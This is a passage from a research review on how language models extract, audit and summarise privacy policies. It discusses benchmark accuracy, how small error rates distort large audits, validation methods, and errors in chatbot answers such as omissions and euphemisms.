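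They wanted more detail than *PolicyGPT*'s labels, which they thought a search for fixed wording could probably find. Their scheme draws on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to know a diagnosis but not to mention it to friends. The scheme divides a sentence into eight parts, shown here for an invented example, "If you agree, we may send your location to our partners to show local offers."

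| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Sender | we |
| Subject (whose data it is) | your |
| Attribute (type of data) | location |
| Recipient | our partners |
| Aim | to show local offers |
| Condition | If you agree |
| Modality (words such as "may" or "must") | may |
| Consequence | Not present |

Two research assistants spent a semester learning the scheme and labelling 16 policies. Chanenson and colleagues turned these labels into 21,588 training examples and 9,252 test examples. In each example, the model is given one sentence and must extract one of the eight parts. When the sentence does not contain that part, the correct answer is "N/A".

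A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo performed best, matching the human label exactly in 90.65% of the tests. It cost $0.23 to $0.44 and took about a minute or less per policy, after a one-time training cost of $195. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo all scored below 20% when Chanenson and colleagues gave them only a prompt and up to five examples.

That gap probably exaggerates how much better the fine-tuned model was at interpreting policies. An exact match requires the same words as the human label, so "services" counts as wrong if the label is "these services". Fine-tuning teaches a model where the annotators usually began and ended a phrase, which is hard to convey with a few examples in a prompt.

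The 90.65% also needs some qualification:

- It includes the examples with the answer "N/A", which were easier. A version of the model with less training got 89% of these right, but only 75% of the examples that contained the part in question.
- The training and test examples came from the same 16 policies, so the score does not show how well the model handles a company whose policy it has never seen.
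- The model read one sentence at a time and could not work out what "this information" meant from an earlier sentence. When Chanenson and colleagues trained a version on whole paragraphs, its accuracy was only 67.75%.

Chanenson and colleagues also examined 37 errors in which both the human and the model had marked some text but disagreed about which words. In 19 cases the two answers meant the same thing, and in nine the human label was wrong. The model was wrong in the other nine, including six in which it misrepresented the policy by leaving out words that affected the meaning.

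The paper concludes that 90.65% is a conservative estimate of accuracy. But an error rate of 9.35% on 9,252 examples means about 865 wrong answers, so the analysis covered around 4% of them. By the paper's calculation, accepting the disputed answers would raise accuracy by only 0.29 percentage points. The unexamined errors would include answers with too many words and cases where the model missed the phrase.

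To compare the model with people, Chanenson and colleagues had two other experts review 5% of the training labels. The experts agreed with 90.57% of them, close to the model's score. However, the two percentages measure different things. The experts judged existing labels, while the model had to produce the exact words itself, and accepting a label is easier than independently choosing the same one.

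Fine-tuning also ties a tool to one version of a model. Cui and colleagues note that OpenAI deprecated the model behind this benchmark about a year after the work. They chose prompting partly so they could move PoliGrapher-LM to a better model without retraining.

### The same tasks on newer models

GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and the early LLaMA models are now several generations old. In early 2026, Aryal and colleagues repeated several of the older extraction tasks with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They used a single prompt for each task, without chunking, fine-tuning or reflection, and tested a short and a more detailed version of each prompt. The ranges below cover both versions.

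| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting data types, recipients and purposes in ten policies: precision | 90.7–91.8% | 91.7–93.4% | PoliGraph, 98.2% |
| The same task: recall | 83.0–84.9% | 72.6–80.2% | PoliGraph, 50.9% |
| Extracting who does what with which data and why, from a sample of sentences: precision | 76.7% | 79.9–96.2% | PurPliance, 79.8% |
| The same task on TikTok's whole policy: precision | 86.1–98.1% | 91.1–98.7% | PurPliance, 83.8% |

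On the counting task, a single prompt to GPT-5.2 achieved about the same precision and recall as PoliGrapher-LM, which used many steps and an older model. The comparison is rough because the tests used different policies and scoring, but it fits Cui and colleagues' prediction that better models would remove the need to break the work into small tasks. The counting task is also forgiving, since a model can count every recipient and data type correctly without matching recipients to the right data types.

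Prompt wording made a large difference, but more detail did not always help. On the sample of sentences, the detailed prompt raised Gemini's precision from 79.9% to 96.2% but left GPT-5.2's unchanged. On the counting task, it lowered Gemini's recall from 80.2% to 72.6%. Results were even less consistent in the search for contradictions. Together, the models found 18 different real contradictions, 15 of which were found by only one of the four combinations of model and prompt.

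Aryal and colleagues also had the models label ten OPP-115 policies for first-party collection and third-party sharing. The best F1 was 79.4%, from Gemini with the short prompt. They compare the models' scores with the original annotators' agreement of 0.76 and conclude that using Gemini is like adding another human annotator. But that figure is a kappa for identifying a category in a segment, so it is not comparable with an F1 for a task that also included details such as the type of information.

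Some researchers now put a whole policy into one prompt. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) describes a program that does this with GPT-5 and asks four questions about what the policy discloses. The prompt tells the model to use only the supplied text and to state clearly when it cannot find an answer.

### Linking practices to data with GPT-5.1

In *Decoding the Legalese*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a more elaborate system based on GPT-5.1 and used it in a large study of website policies. The model first reads the full page, divides it into sections and labels the topics in each. It then lists all the data the company collects, and can refer to this list when it later extracts statements about sharing, retention or users' rights.

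The list helps with terms that a company defines in one section and uses in another. One policy said "optional information" included names, email addresses and payment card details that people chose to provide. A later section explained what the company did with "optional information", and the model linked that use to each item. PoliGrapher-LM could miss this connection if the two sections were in different chunks.

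Tang and colleagues had two team members check a sample of the extracted statements. For each statement, one member first decided whether it was a real statement of the right kind, then filled in the details without seeing the model's answers. If the two sets of answers differed, the other member chose the better one without knowing which was the model's.

Of the 506 statements they checked, 500 were valid, so the model very rarely invented one. The details were less certain:

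| Detail | Person and model agreed | Second person preferred the model | Second person preferred the first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is negative | 389 of 400 | 10 | 1 |
| Broad category of data | 82 of 100 | 8 | 10 |
| Specific type of data | 65 of 100 | 15 | 20 |
| Recipients | 73 of 100 | 19 | 8 |
| Purpose of sharing | 52 of 100 | 30 | 18 |

The result for negative statements is a clear strength, since misreading "not" was a common cause of false contradictions in PolicyLint. The purpose of sharing was the hardest detail to extract, partly because the categories overlap. For example, sharing data to measure how well an advertising campaign works could count as advertising, analytics or both.

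Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is as good as trained experts and sometimes better. For most details, though, their statistical test found no significant preference, and with as few as 18 disagreements it could easily miss a real difference. The comparison also leaves out conditions, such as "if you opt in", because the system has no field for them.

It also does not measure omissions, because the reviewers saw only statements that the model had extracted. Some omissions had causes other than the model's accuracy. OpenAI's content filter blocked the extraction of at least one topic for 699 of the 10,000 websites. Tang and colleagues also excluded sections written for particular audiences, such as residents of one jurisdiction, so the results omit any rights that a company describes only in those sections.

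## Auditing thousands of policies with language models

By running one tool over thousands of policies, researchers can answer questions they couldn't answer from a single policy, such as whether a new law changed what companies disclose, or how many websites name Google as a recipient of data. Regulators could use the same results to decide which companies to investigate. Reading so many policies by hand is impractical. Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025), in *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, collected 703,791 app policies and had people check a sample of 200. Each policy took about 30 minutes, so checking the full collection would take about 350,000 hours.

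### How small error rates distort large audits

Suppose 5% of 10,000 policies say that the company sells health data. A detector finds 95% of these policies and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Policies | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Company says it sells health data | 500 | 475 |
| Company does not say so | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 950 |

The audit would report that 9.5% of policies disclose the practice, almost twice the true share, and half of the flagged companies would be flagged by mistake. The detector's precision is 50% and its F1 is 66% on the real collection, but its precision, recall and F1 would all be 95% in a test with equal numbers of policies with and without the practice.

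The same thing happens with missing disclosures, which regulators often look for. If 95% of policies mention the right to complain to an authority, a detector with the same error rates would report that 950 policies do not mention it and be wrong about half of them.

Researchers who know the detector's error rates can correct the measured share. They subtract the false positive rate from it, then divide by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. Here, the result is (9.5% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%), or 5%. But the correction does not identify which 475 flags are false, and it is sensitive to small errors in the assumed rates. If the researchers put the false positive rate at 3% instead of 5%, they would get 7.1%.

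Comparisons over time are more reliable. If the true share rose from 5% to 10%, the measured share would rise from 9.5% to 14%, or 4.5 percentage points instead of 5. Such comparisons only work if the detector's error rates stay the same, and they might not if a new law leads companies to adopt new wording.

### Four audits

Cory and colleagues tried to mark the exact words in a policy that provide each of 21 kinds of information the GDPR requires. They used one prompt to have a language model mark and label these phrases in a passage, and another to have it correct the result.

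*Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, presented by Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li in 2025, lists 34 clauses that the GDPR or at least one of nine US state laws calls for. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and run. Their program splits each policy into segments of up to 1,000 tokens and prompts the model to decide whether a segment covers a given clause. In earlier attempts with whole policies, the model often missed clauses.

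*Overcoming Language Barriers*, a 2026 study by Nenadic, Rodriguez and Calandrino, gives GPT-5 the full text of each policy and the written rules that the human annotators followed, with all the questions in a single prompt. The model reads German, French, Italian and English policies without translation. The fourth audit, Tang and colleagues' study of 10,000 websites, extracts statements and links them to the data they cover.

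| Study | Policies | Model | Human labels or checks | Result | Weakest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 4,896 websites | Llama-3.1-70B | Segments from three older datasets, plus new labels | Average F1 of 0.94 | Sources of data and contact information, both 0.84 |
| Cory and colleagues | 200 apps, from a collection of 703,791 policies | GPT-4o was the best of eight | Six experts corrected labels drafted by a model | F1 of 0.73 for labels and 0.59 for exact words | Retention period, 0.39 for exact words |
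| Nenadic and colleagues | 35,473 websites, visited twice | GPT-5 | 120 policies, 30 in each language | F1 above 0.90 for six of seven disclosures | Automated decisions, 0.63 |
| Tang and colleagues | 10,000 websites | GPT-5.1 | 506 extracted statements | 52% to 98.5% agreement, depending on the detail | Purpose of sharing, 52% |

Cory and colleagues' scores come from the first version of their paper, from March 2025. In the version published in 2026, they tested seven models and added steps that classify each passage and retrieve relevant material for the prompt. They report that these steps significantly improved accuracy.

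Xie and colleagues took their test labels for about half of the clauses from older public datasets, including OPP-115. Nenadic and colleagues labelled new policies partly because language models may have seen such datasets in training, which could inflate the scores.

### Finding a clause and finding its exact words

Data retention was among Xie and colleagues' best results, with an F1 of 0.96 or 0.97 depending on the dataset. In Cory and colleagues' test of exact words, no model scored above 0.39 for it. The tasks are very different. Consider this invented sentence:

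> We keep your order history for six years after your last purchase, unless the law requires us to keep it longer.

Llama only had to recognise that a passage like this covers retention, whereas Cory and colleagues' models had to mark the smallest phrase that expresses the disclosure, including any words that limit it. The researchers scored each marked phrase against the experts' version by averaging word overlap and similarity of meaning, and counted the phrase as correct if its score passed a threshold.

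Retention periods usually appear in long explanatory sentences, which makes it hard to tell where the relevant phrase begins and ends. Contact details are short, and GPT-4o scored 0.86 for those of the controller (the organisation responsible for the data). The models also tended to mark a list such as "your name, e-mail address and browser type" as one item, while the experts marked three. The low scores therefore come partly from disagreements about boundaries, and may understate how well the models interpreted the text.

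Auditors can use Xie and colleagues' method to count how many policies mention retention. To report how long companies keep data, they need the more detailed extraction, which is much less reliable.

Cory and colleagues' correction step usually raised recall but lowered precision. With Llama 3.3, for example, recall for labels rose from 82% to 85% while precision fell from 53% to 40%. The small gain in recall does not justify the loss of precision in a collection where most passages do not contain a given disclosure.

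### Rare clauses

Xie and colleagues tested the model on almost every clause using equal numbers of segments with and without it, although some clauses are rare in practice. One rare clause covers how a company gets permission to sell the data of people under 16. The model found this clause on 3% of the websites, or about 147, and had an F1 of 0.95 on a test set of 50 segments with the clause and 50 without.

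If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of the policies without this clause, about 48 of the 147 findings would be false. A test with 50 negative examples is too small to rule this out, because a detector with a 1% error rate would classify all 50 correctly about 60% of the time. Errors also build up when a program checks a policy in segments. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of segments at random, it would wrongly flag almost 10% of ten-segment policies. The real share of policies wrongly flagged for this clause must be lower than 10%, since the model found the clause on only 3% of websites, but the test does not show how much lower.

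Xie and colleagues could not find enough examples of even rarer clauses. The model's perfect F1 score for notices about selling biometric data is based on a single policy segment containing such a notice.

Nenadic and colleagues chose their test policies at random, so rare disclosures are about as rare in the test as in the collection. This makes the test more realistic but leaves few examples to score. Only 15 of the 120 documents mention automated decisions, with three or four in each language. The F1 for this disclosure was 0.73 in German and French, 0.60 in English and 0.33 in Italian. The 95% confidence interval for the F1 across all four languages combined is 0.44 to 0.79. The researchers would have had to label about 400 randomly chosen documents to get 50 examples.

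Cory and colleagues found that their models too often applied the labels for uncommon disclosures, such as whether a person is obliged to provide data, and that this lowered precision.

### Measuring the effect of a law

Nenadic and colleagues studied whether a September 2023 revision of Swiss privacy law changed companies' policies. They collected policies about a week before the revision took effect and again about a month later. For comparison, they used German, Austrian, French and Italian websites, which the Swiss law did not directly affect.

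The share of policies mentioning the right to data portability (getting a copy of one's data to use elsewhere) rose by 4.9 percentage points among Swiss websites with little or no EU traffic and by 0.1 points among the comparison websites. The share mentioning the right to complain to an authority rose by 4.2 points among the Swiss websites and did not change among the others. The GDPR requires policies to mention both rights, but Swiss law requires neither. The researchers therefore consider the result consistent with EU law influencing companies elsewhere.

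The findings on portability and complaints are fairly secure because GPT-5's F1 scores were high (0.94 and 1.00) and any consistent errors would largely cancel out in a comparison of this kind. The 1.7-point rise in mentions of automated decisions is less certain because the model was much worse at detecting them.

However, a model's errors on different policies are not always independent. At least 18% of the October policies on these Swiss websites came from generators, programs that assemble a policy from standard clauses. Of the policies made with one German generator, eRecht24, 92.3% contain the same paragraph about users' rights. If a model misread that paragraph, it would make the same mistake in more than 140 policies. The 30 German documents in the test set probably include at most one such policy, so the test might not reveal the mistake.

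### Turning extractions into company scores

Tang and colleagues used the statements they extracted to score each policy on completeness, transparency, user protection and business interest. The completeness score depends partly on how many of six practices, such as retention and sharing, the policy describes for each type of data. If the model misses a statement about retention, the score falls as if the company had left it out.

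Small changes in wording can also affect the scores. TikTok's user protection score fell between its 2024 and 2026 policies, mainly because the company removed a phrase that limited remote access by other companies in its group to an "as needed" basis. A model that overlooked the phrase in the older policy could have missed the change.

Tang and colleagues tested their method by replacing their own weights for the user protection and business interest scores with weights based on a survey of 50 people with relevant expertise. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 98%. This is good evidence that the choice of weights matters little, but both rankings used the same extracted statements, so the test does not measure the effect of extraction errors.

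### Blind and non-blind validation

In blind validation, a person labels the text before seeing the model's output, and researchers then compare the two. In non-blind validation, the person sees the output and approves, rejects or corrects it. This is faster, but reviewers tend to accept the model's suggestions. Non-blind validation also counts any answer the reviewer finds acceptable as correct, whereas blind validation requires the person and the model to choose the same answer. Ambiguous wording therefore lowers the score more in blind validation.

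Tang and colleagues used a blind test to measure accuracy better than the earlier, non-blind study they built on. The test was blind only for the details of each extracted statement. Reviewers saw the statement itself when they decided whether it was valid, and they accepted about 99%. Agreement on the details was lower, but the gap does not directly measure the effect of blinding, because recognising a valid statement is easier than choosing its details.

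The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how disputed answers are scored. For the purpose of sharing, accuracy is 52% if the model's answer has to match the first reviewer's. It rises to 82% if an answer also counts as correct when the second reviewer, who judged the disagreements, preferred it. For recipients, the same change raises accuracy from 73% to 92%. Someone who saw only the model's answers might have accepted even more of them.

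Cory and colleagues created their ground truth by non-blind correction. Two people independently revised the labels that a model had drafted for each passage, and a panel of experts settled their disagreements. Having two reviewers helps catch careless mistakes, but both started from the same draft. If both reviewers overlooked a disclosure that the draft had missed, the ground truth would omit it, and a tested model that also missed it would not be penalised. If one of the tested models wrote the draft, it would have an advantage.

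Nenadic and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their annotators labelled the 120 documents independently, then a lawyer reviewed every disagreement with the model and corrected 21 clear human errors. These were less than 2% of the labels, and seven came from a single misclassified document. The review did not cover cases where an annotator and the model made the same mistake, so the corrections could only raise the model's score. Nenadic and colleagues also report scores on the original labels, where they describe the model's performance as robust.

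### Logic engines and data-flow graphs

Some systems use a language model only to extract statements and leave the conclusions to ordinary software. *Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (Zhao, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, PoliAnalyzer, which checks policies against a user's preferences. Versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini extract the types of data, purposes and parties from each line of a policy. They match the data and purposes to terms in the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a standard list in which some terms include others. PoliAnalyzer then writes each practice in a formal language, and a logic engine applies fixed rules to compare it with the user's preferences, which are written in the same language.

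Suppose a user forbids sharing their location for marketing, and a policy contains this invented sentence:

> If you opt in, we share your location with partners for personalised advertising.

If the vocabulary lists personalised advertising as a kind of marketing, the engine will report a conflict every time and can show the sentence that caused it. A language model comparing the policy with the preference directly might miss the connection or answer differently on another run, and the formal step removes these reasoning errors.

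Extraction errors lead to errors in the engine's results. If the model misses the sentence, or classifies the purpose as providing a service, the engine finds no conflict. The formal statements typically record the data, the purpose and any recipients, but not conditions such as "if you opt in", so the engine would report a conflict even for someone who never opts in.

Zhao and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.9 to 1.0 on most extraction tasks. These averages are high partly because most segments contain nothing to extract, and the models identify those segments well. On segments with something to extract, scores were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. The fine-tuned GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.93 for classifying purposes overall, but only 0.56 on segments that contained one.

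The researchers then compared the policies of 100 popular websites with 23 sets of preferences based on earlier studies of users. On average, 4.8% of the segments conflicted with a user's preferences, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that users could concentrate on those segments. But users who read only those would not see the conflicts that the models had missed.

Pr2Graph, the knowledge graph presented in *An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies*, stores the extracted practices using terms from the same vocabulary. Other software can then translate them into formal policies.

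LADFA, tried on ten policies from the car industry, instead produces graphs of how personal data moves between parties. Software can then reliably count the kinds of data that reach an insurer, for example, or find every party that receives driving data. The count will still be wrong if the language model names the wrong recipient. If the model misses a transfer, the error is harder to notice, because the graph looks the same as if the company didn't share the data.

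### Policies that never reach the model

Audits also lose many policies before a model reads anything. Xie and colleagues started with 101,249 websites and found a policy they could confidently use for less than a fifth of them:

| Outcome | Websites |
|---|---|
| English policy on the website's own domain | 18,442 |
| Possible policy, but less certain | 6,684 |
| Website or policy not in English | 48,178 |
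| No policy found | 22,311 |
| Blank or placeholder homepage | 3,056 |
| Page could not be loaded | 2,578 |

Xie and colleagues checked 100 websites from each of the top two groups by hand. The program had found the right policy for 99 in the first group but only 76 in the second, where most errors were policies belonging to another company. For example, a website that uses a Google service may link to Google's policy, and a crawler can collect that instead of the website's own. The researchers used only the first group in their audit.

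Tang and colleagues had no usable text for 650 websites of companies in the Russell 3000, an index of US firms. The most common reason, accounting for 44% of these websites, was that the page had fewer than 5,000 characters. They excluded such short pages because these usually came from organisations that collect little data. In another 39% of cases, the crawler found no candidate page. Their averages therefore describe companies with longer policies that a crawler can easily find.

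The share of policies that Nenadic and colleagues' scraper found ranged from 78% in German to 91% in Italian. The scraper did worst in German, the language of most of the Swiss policies in their study.

If a document is incomplete, an audit can record a disclosure as missing even though the model read the text correctly. Xie and colleagues found that a popular text-extraction program and Chrome's reading mode often returned blank output for tables, which many companies use for disclosures required by California law, so they switched to a tool that preserves tables. In their manual check of the most reliable group, the only error came from a page that just linked to several separate policies.

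A crawler that looks for links containing the word "privacy" can also miss a separate cookie notice, such as the one Amazon's policy refers to. Nenadic and colleagues' scraper saved only the most likely policy page from each website, so it could not collect separate versions for different countries or languages. If a company describes its Swiss customers' rights on a second page, the audit may wrongly record those rights as missing.

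The text can also be out of date. PoliAnalyzer's list of popular websites dates from July 2024, but Zhao and colleagues took the policies from a historical dataset first described in 2021, so some of the conflicts they report may come from clauses the companies had already changed.

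## Summaries and chat answers for ordinary readers

Researchers who run a tool over thousands of policies can estimate its error rate from a sample and correct their totals. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an app shares their location gets only one answer and can't correct for errors this way. They are also unlikely to check the answer against the policy, because they asked the chatbot so they wouldn't have to read the policy themselves.

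Readers can also assume that a company doesn't do something because the summary doesn't mention it. If a summary lists five kinds of data but not health data, many people will conclude that the company doesn't collect health data.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on presenting privacy policies visually and found a shift from adding information towards condensing it. Condensing a policy leaves out details, and it can also change the strength of a statement. Dewri (2025), in *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents*, uses "overstatement" for output that turns "may" into "will" or drops an exception. For example, a model could shorten the invented sentence "You may ask us to delete your data, subject to our legal obligations" to "You can delete your data at any time."

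### Early tests of chatbots

*GenAIPABench* (Hamid, Samidi and colleagues, 2024) is a standardised test for chatbots that explain privacy policies. Its 32 questions, four on each of eight topics such as security and user control, come from companies' FAQs, online forums and an earlier survey of users. Two experts wrote model answers for five policies and checked each other's work. Human analysts use these to rate a chatbot's answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, completeness and references to sources. Rating completeness separately is useful because an accurate answer can still leave out something important.

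The chatbot answers the questions under three conditions: with only the policy's name, with the policy's text, and after summarising the policy. Comparing the answers from the last two conditions can show how much information the summary lost. The test also includes reworded versions of each question to check for consistency, but some rewordings change the meaning. For example, "Does [the company] minimize data retention periods?" becomes a question about keeping data "for less time", without specifying less than what.

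Hamid and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Bard and Bing AI and found them promising, but reported problems with complex questions, consistency and checking sources. Newer products have since replaced all three.

Dewri shows what such problems look like in individual answers. He gave GPT-4o the privacy policy of IEEE, an engineering association, and asked it four questions:

- **Can I opt out of data collection?** GPT-4o answered yes and suggested using the unsubscribe option in IEEE's messages. The policy does not mention opting out of collection, so a reader could unsubscribe and wrongly believe that IEEE had stopped collecting their data.
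- **What may IEEE share with third parties?** The answer left out details such as usage statistics and conference registrations. When Dewri told the model to read each paragraph carefully and list the data, it found more of them but not all.
- **What does IEEE use each type of data for?** The model gave plausible purposes for emergency contacts and location, though the policy states none. It stopped doing this when Dewri asked for purposes "explicitly stated" in the policy.
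- **Will IEEE erase my data under the GDPR?** The answer began with "Yes" and did not mention the law's exceptions, such as data that a company needs for legal claims. They appeared only after Dewri asked for a comprehensive answer.

In three of the four cases, more careful wording improved the answer. But someone who has not read the policy has little reason to ask again, because the first answer looks complete. Dewri chose these examples to illustrate types of error, so they do not show how often each occurs.

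*APPSI-139* (2026), which presents a collection of app policies and summaries, compares summaries of an excerpt from one policy. Llama 3 and Kimi produced fragmented summaries, while GPT-4o copied almost the whole text. The comparison is weak evidence about the models because it covers only one excerpt and the judges had developed a competing model, but it does show that a summary can be free of errors because it barely condenses the text.

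### PRISMe's dashboard and chat

In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) counted errors in chat answers. They developed PRISMe, a Chrome extension that rates a website's privacy policy and answers questions about it, and tested it with 22 people.

When a user visits a website, PRISMe fetches the policy and sends the full text to GPT-4o. It prompts the model to act as a data protection expert who also sits on an ethics council. The model chooses criteria that suit the website, so a health service and a bookshop may get different ones, and scores the policy on each from 1 to 5. PRISMe averages the scores and shows a smiley that is green for averages above 3, yellow from 2.5 to 3 and red below 2.5.

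Clicking the smiley opens an overview of the criteria that scored below 3. A dashboard shows all the scores with explanations. Users can then open a chat about one criterion or the policy in general, and type a question or choose one of three suggestions. They can also set how long and how technical the answers should be.

As with ToS;DR's classes, a low score on one criterion may not show in the average. Four participants were confused when a green smiley appeared with a warning.

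Freiberger and colleagues set the colour thresholds using 20 websites that ToS;DR had rated well or badly. They also showed sample assessments to an ethicist and a lawyer, who found them sensible. The researchers acknowledge that this does not replace systematic validation, which would require an agreed ground truth for such scores.

The participants ranged from people with little knowledge of data protection to a data protection officer, and all of them said they rarely or never read privacy policies. They used PRISMe to explore a news website and PayPal, to choose between four online bookshops with identical prices, and to look up websites of their choice. These tasks took about half an hour. The participants asked 368 questions in total, between 4 and 46 each.

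Participants liked the PRISMe extension, giving it 88.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where 68 to 70 is typical. Everyone said the simpler language helped them understand the policies. However, Freiberger and colleagues did not test comprehension or compare PRISMe with reading the policy. The PI-Extract study did both, so it is stronger evidence that a tool can improve understanding.

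### Problems in 60 of 368 answers

The researchers examined every chat answer and found eight kinds of problem. An earlier paper on the same study, *You don’t need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), reports problems in 60 answers, or 16.3%.

| Problem | Answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete policy text | 13 | PRISMe had fetched only part of a policy, and the model reported no clear details about security |
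| Omitted information | 12 | The model said the policy explained something "under the relevant sections", without giving the explanation |
| Euphemistic language | 12 | The model concluded that TikTok shares data mainly within the company and with "trusted partners" |
| Generic answer | 8 | The model said users could withdraw consent by changing "certain settings" |
| Hallucination | 5 | The model said external auditors checked PayPal's anonymisation, which the policy did not specify |
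| Missing page features | 4 | The model could not provide a link to a form because it had only the page's plain text |
| Misunderstood question | 4 | A participant asked for all the assessment categories and got a summary of the most important ones |
| Mixed signals | 2 | The model said that PayPal did not limit itself to necessary data, then that it took steps to do so |

Omissions and euphemisms were each more than twice as common as hallucinations. The 13 answers based on incomplete text had a similar effect to omissions, because the information they lacked might have been in the part that PRISMe failed to fetch.

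The hallucination count uses a narrow definition. When the model filled a gap in the policy with general knowledge, the researchers did not count the statement as a hallucination if it was true and did not conflict with the policy. Counting every statement without a basis in the policy could give a higher figure. The answers did not show users which statements came from general knowledge, so a reader could mistake a description of what companies usually do for a commitment by this company.

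One of the five hallucinations was potentially harmful because the model recommended a service with worse privacy practices. Another came from a question about who a company's "trusted partners" were. The policy did not define them, so the model made up an answer.

Euphemisms are harder to classify. If a policy mentions "trusted partners", an answer that repeats the phrase is faithful to the text and would pass a test of precision and recall. But readers want an independent explanation, and repeating the phrase presents the company's favourable description as the tool's own judgement. Such reassuring language irritated three participants.

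Freiberger and colleagues note that privacy laws do not prevent companies from using persuasive language. A company could also word its policy to get a better assessment from a model, and they warn of an arms race between such companies and the developers of assessment tools.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

After the study, Freiberger and colleagues changed the chat to use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a method in which software searches a document for passages relevant to a question and has a language model write an answer based on them. PriBot also searched for relevant passages, but it quoted them instead of writing an answer. PRISMe's version works as follows:

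1. It splits the policy into chunks according to meaning.
2. A second model converts the question and each chunk into vectors, as Polisis did with single words, so that the software can compare their meanings.
3. The software selects up to four chunks whose similarity to the question is at least 0.5.
4. The language model answers from these chunks. If they do not contain enough information, it has to say that it cannot answer reliably. It can add general advice, but must mark it as such.

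The researchers left out 29 follow-up questions that depended on earlier messages and ran the other 339 through the new system.

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, faithful to the policy | 185 |
| Answer with a problem | 11 |
| No answer: the information was not in the policy | 45 |
| No answer: the policy was vague or only implied the information | 42 |
| No answer: PRISMe had fetched only part of the policy | 13 |
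| No answer: the search missed the information, or the question required the whole policy | 43 |

None of the 196 answers contained a hallucination or euphemistic language, and 40 were noticeably more precise than before. Many refusals were also useful. For example, a participant asked how a company made sure it collected only necessary data. The policy did not describe a process, which a reader would benefit from knowing.

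Omissions fell from 12 to 5, largely because the system answered far fewer questions. The share of answers with omissions fell only slightly, from 3.3% to 2.6%. In all five remaining cases, the search had not returned every user right or every third party listed in the policy.

The system also failed to answer 43 questions (13%), either because its search failed or because it could not process the policy as a whole. For example, it gave no answer to a question about security measures, although the policy listed "firewalls, data encryption, and access controls". This is better than a false answer, since the reader at least knows something is missing. But the system declined 42% of all the questions, and nobody has tested how users would respond to that, as the researchers replayed the old questions and judged the answers themselves.

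The researchers also tried a stricter version that answered only from the policy. It eliminated mixed signals but could not give the general advice that participants had liked. When they allowed general advice again, as long as it was marked, two answers included advice that seemed to conflict with the policy.

### An exception the search does not find

RAG can also produce a false answer when the search finds the main rule but misses an exception. Suppose someone with a free account asks an app's chatbot, "Do you share my location with advertisers?" The passages and similarity scores below are invented.

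| Passage in the policy | Similarity | Given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| We do not share your location with advertisers. | 0.88 | Yes |
| We use your location to show you nearby shops. | 0.71 | Yes |
| Advertisers pay us to display their ads in the app. | 0.66 | Yes |
| You can turn off location access in your phone's settings. | 0.62 | Yes |
| The promises in section 3 do not apply to free accounts. | 0.31 | No |

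If the first passage is in section 3, the policy's promise does not cover people with free accounts. The exception is not in the model's input, so the model answers, "No, the company does not share your location with advertisers."

The answer matches a real sentence in the policy, so a quotation check would accept it. The instruction to refuse doesn't help either, because the passages seem to answer the question fully. The exception gets a low search score because it doesn't mention location or advertisers. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would still leave it out, because the other four passages fill all the available places.

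The software could follow references between sections, or give the model the whole policy. Freiberger and colleagues suggest using the whole policy for questions that need a broader view. However, some exceptions are not in the policy. For Dewri's question about erasure, the exceptions came from the GDPR, so a system that answers only from the policy could not have included them.

### Omissions with the whole policy in the prompt

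A model can leave information out of its answers even when it has the whole policy. PRISMe's original chat had the full text of most policies and still produced 12 answers with omissions.

Mori, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability*, tested this more directly. They wrote a short Japanese privacy policy for a fictional step-counting app, then created four versions with different obstacles to understanding. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered seven multiple-choice questions about each version ten times. Each of 449 people answered the same questions about one version.

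In one version of the policy, the main section described some uses of personal data, and a separate section on joint use added that the company used email addresses for advertising. GPT-4o and Gemini missed the advertising in all ten attempts, while Claude found it every time. Only 23% of the people found it. The policy was 1,720 characters long, so its length cannot explain the omission. The researchers had set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so the ten attempts are closer to one test than to ten independent ones.

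Another version listed the types of data and the purposes separately. The correct answer was that the policy did not specify which data served which purpose, but no model ever chose it. GPT-4o and Claude assumed that the company used all the data for all the purposes. Only 6.5% of the people answered correctly.

Overall, GPT-4o answered 85.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the people. The paper gives 85.2% as the average for all three models, but the average from its detailed results is about 80%. All three did better than the people, who overlooked details and had trouble with technical terms. An imperfect answer from a model may therefore be an improvement for someone who would otherwise skim the policy.

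Mori and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the policies of 19 real Android apps. The model had to choose which of 210 combinations of data and purpose applied, and the researchers compared its choices with the apps' privacy labels on Google Play. It missed a large share of the combinations on the labels but rarely chose one that the labels did not list. Some of the misses may not be model errors, because developers fill in the labels themselves and could list practices that their policies do not mention.

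### Readers' trust in the answers

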